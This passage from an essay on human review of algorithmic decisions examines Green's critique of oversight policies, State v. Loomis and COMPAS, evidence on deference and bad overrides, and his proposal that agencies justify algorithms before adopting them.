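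The British regulator, the ICO, has suggested something like this. *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping exercises" in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". The ICO presumably means that the organisation should plant misleading information to see whether reviewers disagree, although read literally, the wording would mislead only reviewers who had already disagreed. The ICO offers the exercise as an option, but it expects organisations to give reviewers manageable caseloads and adequate training, and to log overrides with reasons.

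A log like that could discourage overrides if agreement required no explanation. But the ICO also wants a record of what reviewers decided and what they considered. If this covered agreements too, agreeing and overriding would require more similar amounts of paperwork. An officer could still write "considered contract" without having given the contract any weight, and the only way to detect this would be to change the contract and see whether the decision changes.

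### Green's argument

Green, who surveyed 41 oversight policies, doubts that better procedures will be enough. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For review to be meaningful, people must not depend on the algorithm, and must weigh all the relevant information themselves.
2. People who see a score often defer to it, or pay more attention to whatever it measures. When they override it, they often make the decision worse.
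3. Training does not cure this.
4. Rules that allow an algorithm because a person reviews it therefore give false assurance. They protect bad systems from scrutiny and shift the blame to front-line staff.
5. Agencies should instead have to show that an algorithm, and the proposed way of reviewing it, works before they adopt it.

His main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court worried about errors, bias and due process, so it required a list of concerns to accompany the scores and otherwise relied on judges' discretion. Judges could use a score to inform a sentence but not to determine it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless" of the score.

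Green considers this contradictory, because scores that are not allowed to change any sentence cannot improve sentencing, so courts would have no reason to use them. He thinks a court with serious doubts about COMPAS should have examined the tool more closely or kept judges from using it.

The contradiction is less complete than he suggests, because a score can be useful across many cases without affecting a particular one. The court found that the score had made no difference to Loomis, and did not have to hold that scores must never make a difference to anybody. But its finding relied on knowing what sentence a judge would have passed without the score, and people are bad at knowing this. In the dice experiment, most of the lawyers said that the prosecutor's number was irrelevant, yet it changed their sentences by months. The court would have had much better evidence if the judge had recorded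 a sentence before opening the COMPAS report.

### Objections to each step

The European guidelines require reviewers to consider the relevant data, but they don't require independence. An accurate score is relevant, so an officer who starts from 30% and adjusts for the contract does the job properly despite depending heavily on the algorithm. It would be enough for a sufficiently strong fact to change the officer's decision, and an auditor can test whether it does. Green's stricter standard makes more sense for questions that the score doesn't address, such as how much punishment somebody deserves.

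The evidence that people defer is also mixed. Radiologists' use of the patient's history did not detectably fall when they saw an AI's probabilities, and Allegheny County's workers caught many wrong scores. The results of the experiments on attention to risk could have other explanations. But Green's argument doesn't depend on everyone deferring, because bad overrides also defeat the purpose of review. The later finding that about 90% of bail judges in one city did worse than the algorithm supports him on this. An agency has to find out which problem it has, because staff who defer need to check recommendations more closely, while staff who override badly need to override less often.

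On training and design, Green accepts that judge-first review can help, and calls the possible improvement an open empirical question. His deeper worry is that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes. This objection is strong where staff and algorithm have the same data, but weaker where staff have relevant information the algorithm lacks. A manager can know that a late worker was at the dentist without being better than the algorithm at predicting performance.

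Warnings might also work better than he allows. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduced how much non-experts absorbed an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. The caution based on the *Loomis* wording had no detectable effect on people who saw COMPAS scores, but it didn't tell them which scores were wrong or by how much, so they could do little with it.

The claim about false assurance concerns politics more than psychology. Green describes how Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a mere second opinion. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. These cases show that institutions use human review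 as a defence, but neither they nor any survey of policy documents can show that the institutions would have given up the systems without it.

### Proving that a system works before adopting it

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first write a report justifying its plan. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be ruled out however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should mostly decide, and too much human involvement could make things worse. People should decide alone when the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In cases between these two, people should decide by default, with the algorithm's help only if careful research shows a benefit.

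The agency would test any proposed review on lay people, then in a laboratory on staff like its own, and keep monitoring it after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have needed the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

One objection is that critics of human review use the wrong comparison. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that what matters in practice is whether doctors do better with AI than without it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone averaged 87%. Doctors who used it scored 82% or 85%, so they seem to have added nothing to the AI, but they did much better than the 75% that doctors scored without it. The right comparison depends on which alternatives are available. A court that must leave sentencing to a judge should compare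 judges who see scores with judges who don't. A bank that may lawfully automate its decisions should also compare its officers with the score alone.

This objection weakens Green's evidence more than his proposal, because much of that evidence shows people doing worse than an algorithm would, while the test under his rule is already whether the algorithm improves human decisions. The proposal's weakness is that, when evidence is lacking, it favours unaided people, whose decisions nobody has had to justify in the same way. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, access to a child welfare score reduced injuries to children, so an agency that waited years for approval could have left some children unprotected. Laboratory tests may also predict practice poorly, since teams in Douglas County discuss cases in ways that online workers don't. Green's rule would work better if it allowed small randomised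 trials in the workplace before full approval.

Review serves accountability as well as accuracy. A person who has lost a benefit may want an official who will listen, give reasons and answer for the decision, even if the official predicts no better than the algorithm. Green replies that front-line staff often end up answering for choices their managers and suppliers made. That is a good reason to hold managers responsible too, but someone must still be able to deal with the individual case. Even if a city council has approved the algorithm, a claimant whose record contains another person's debt needs an official with the time and authority to correct it. Green himself does not propose simply removing human oversight.
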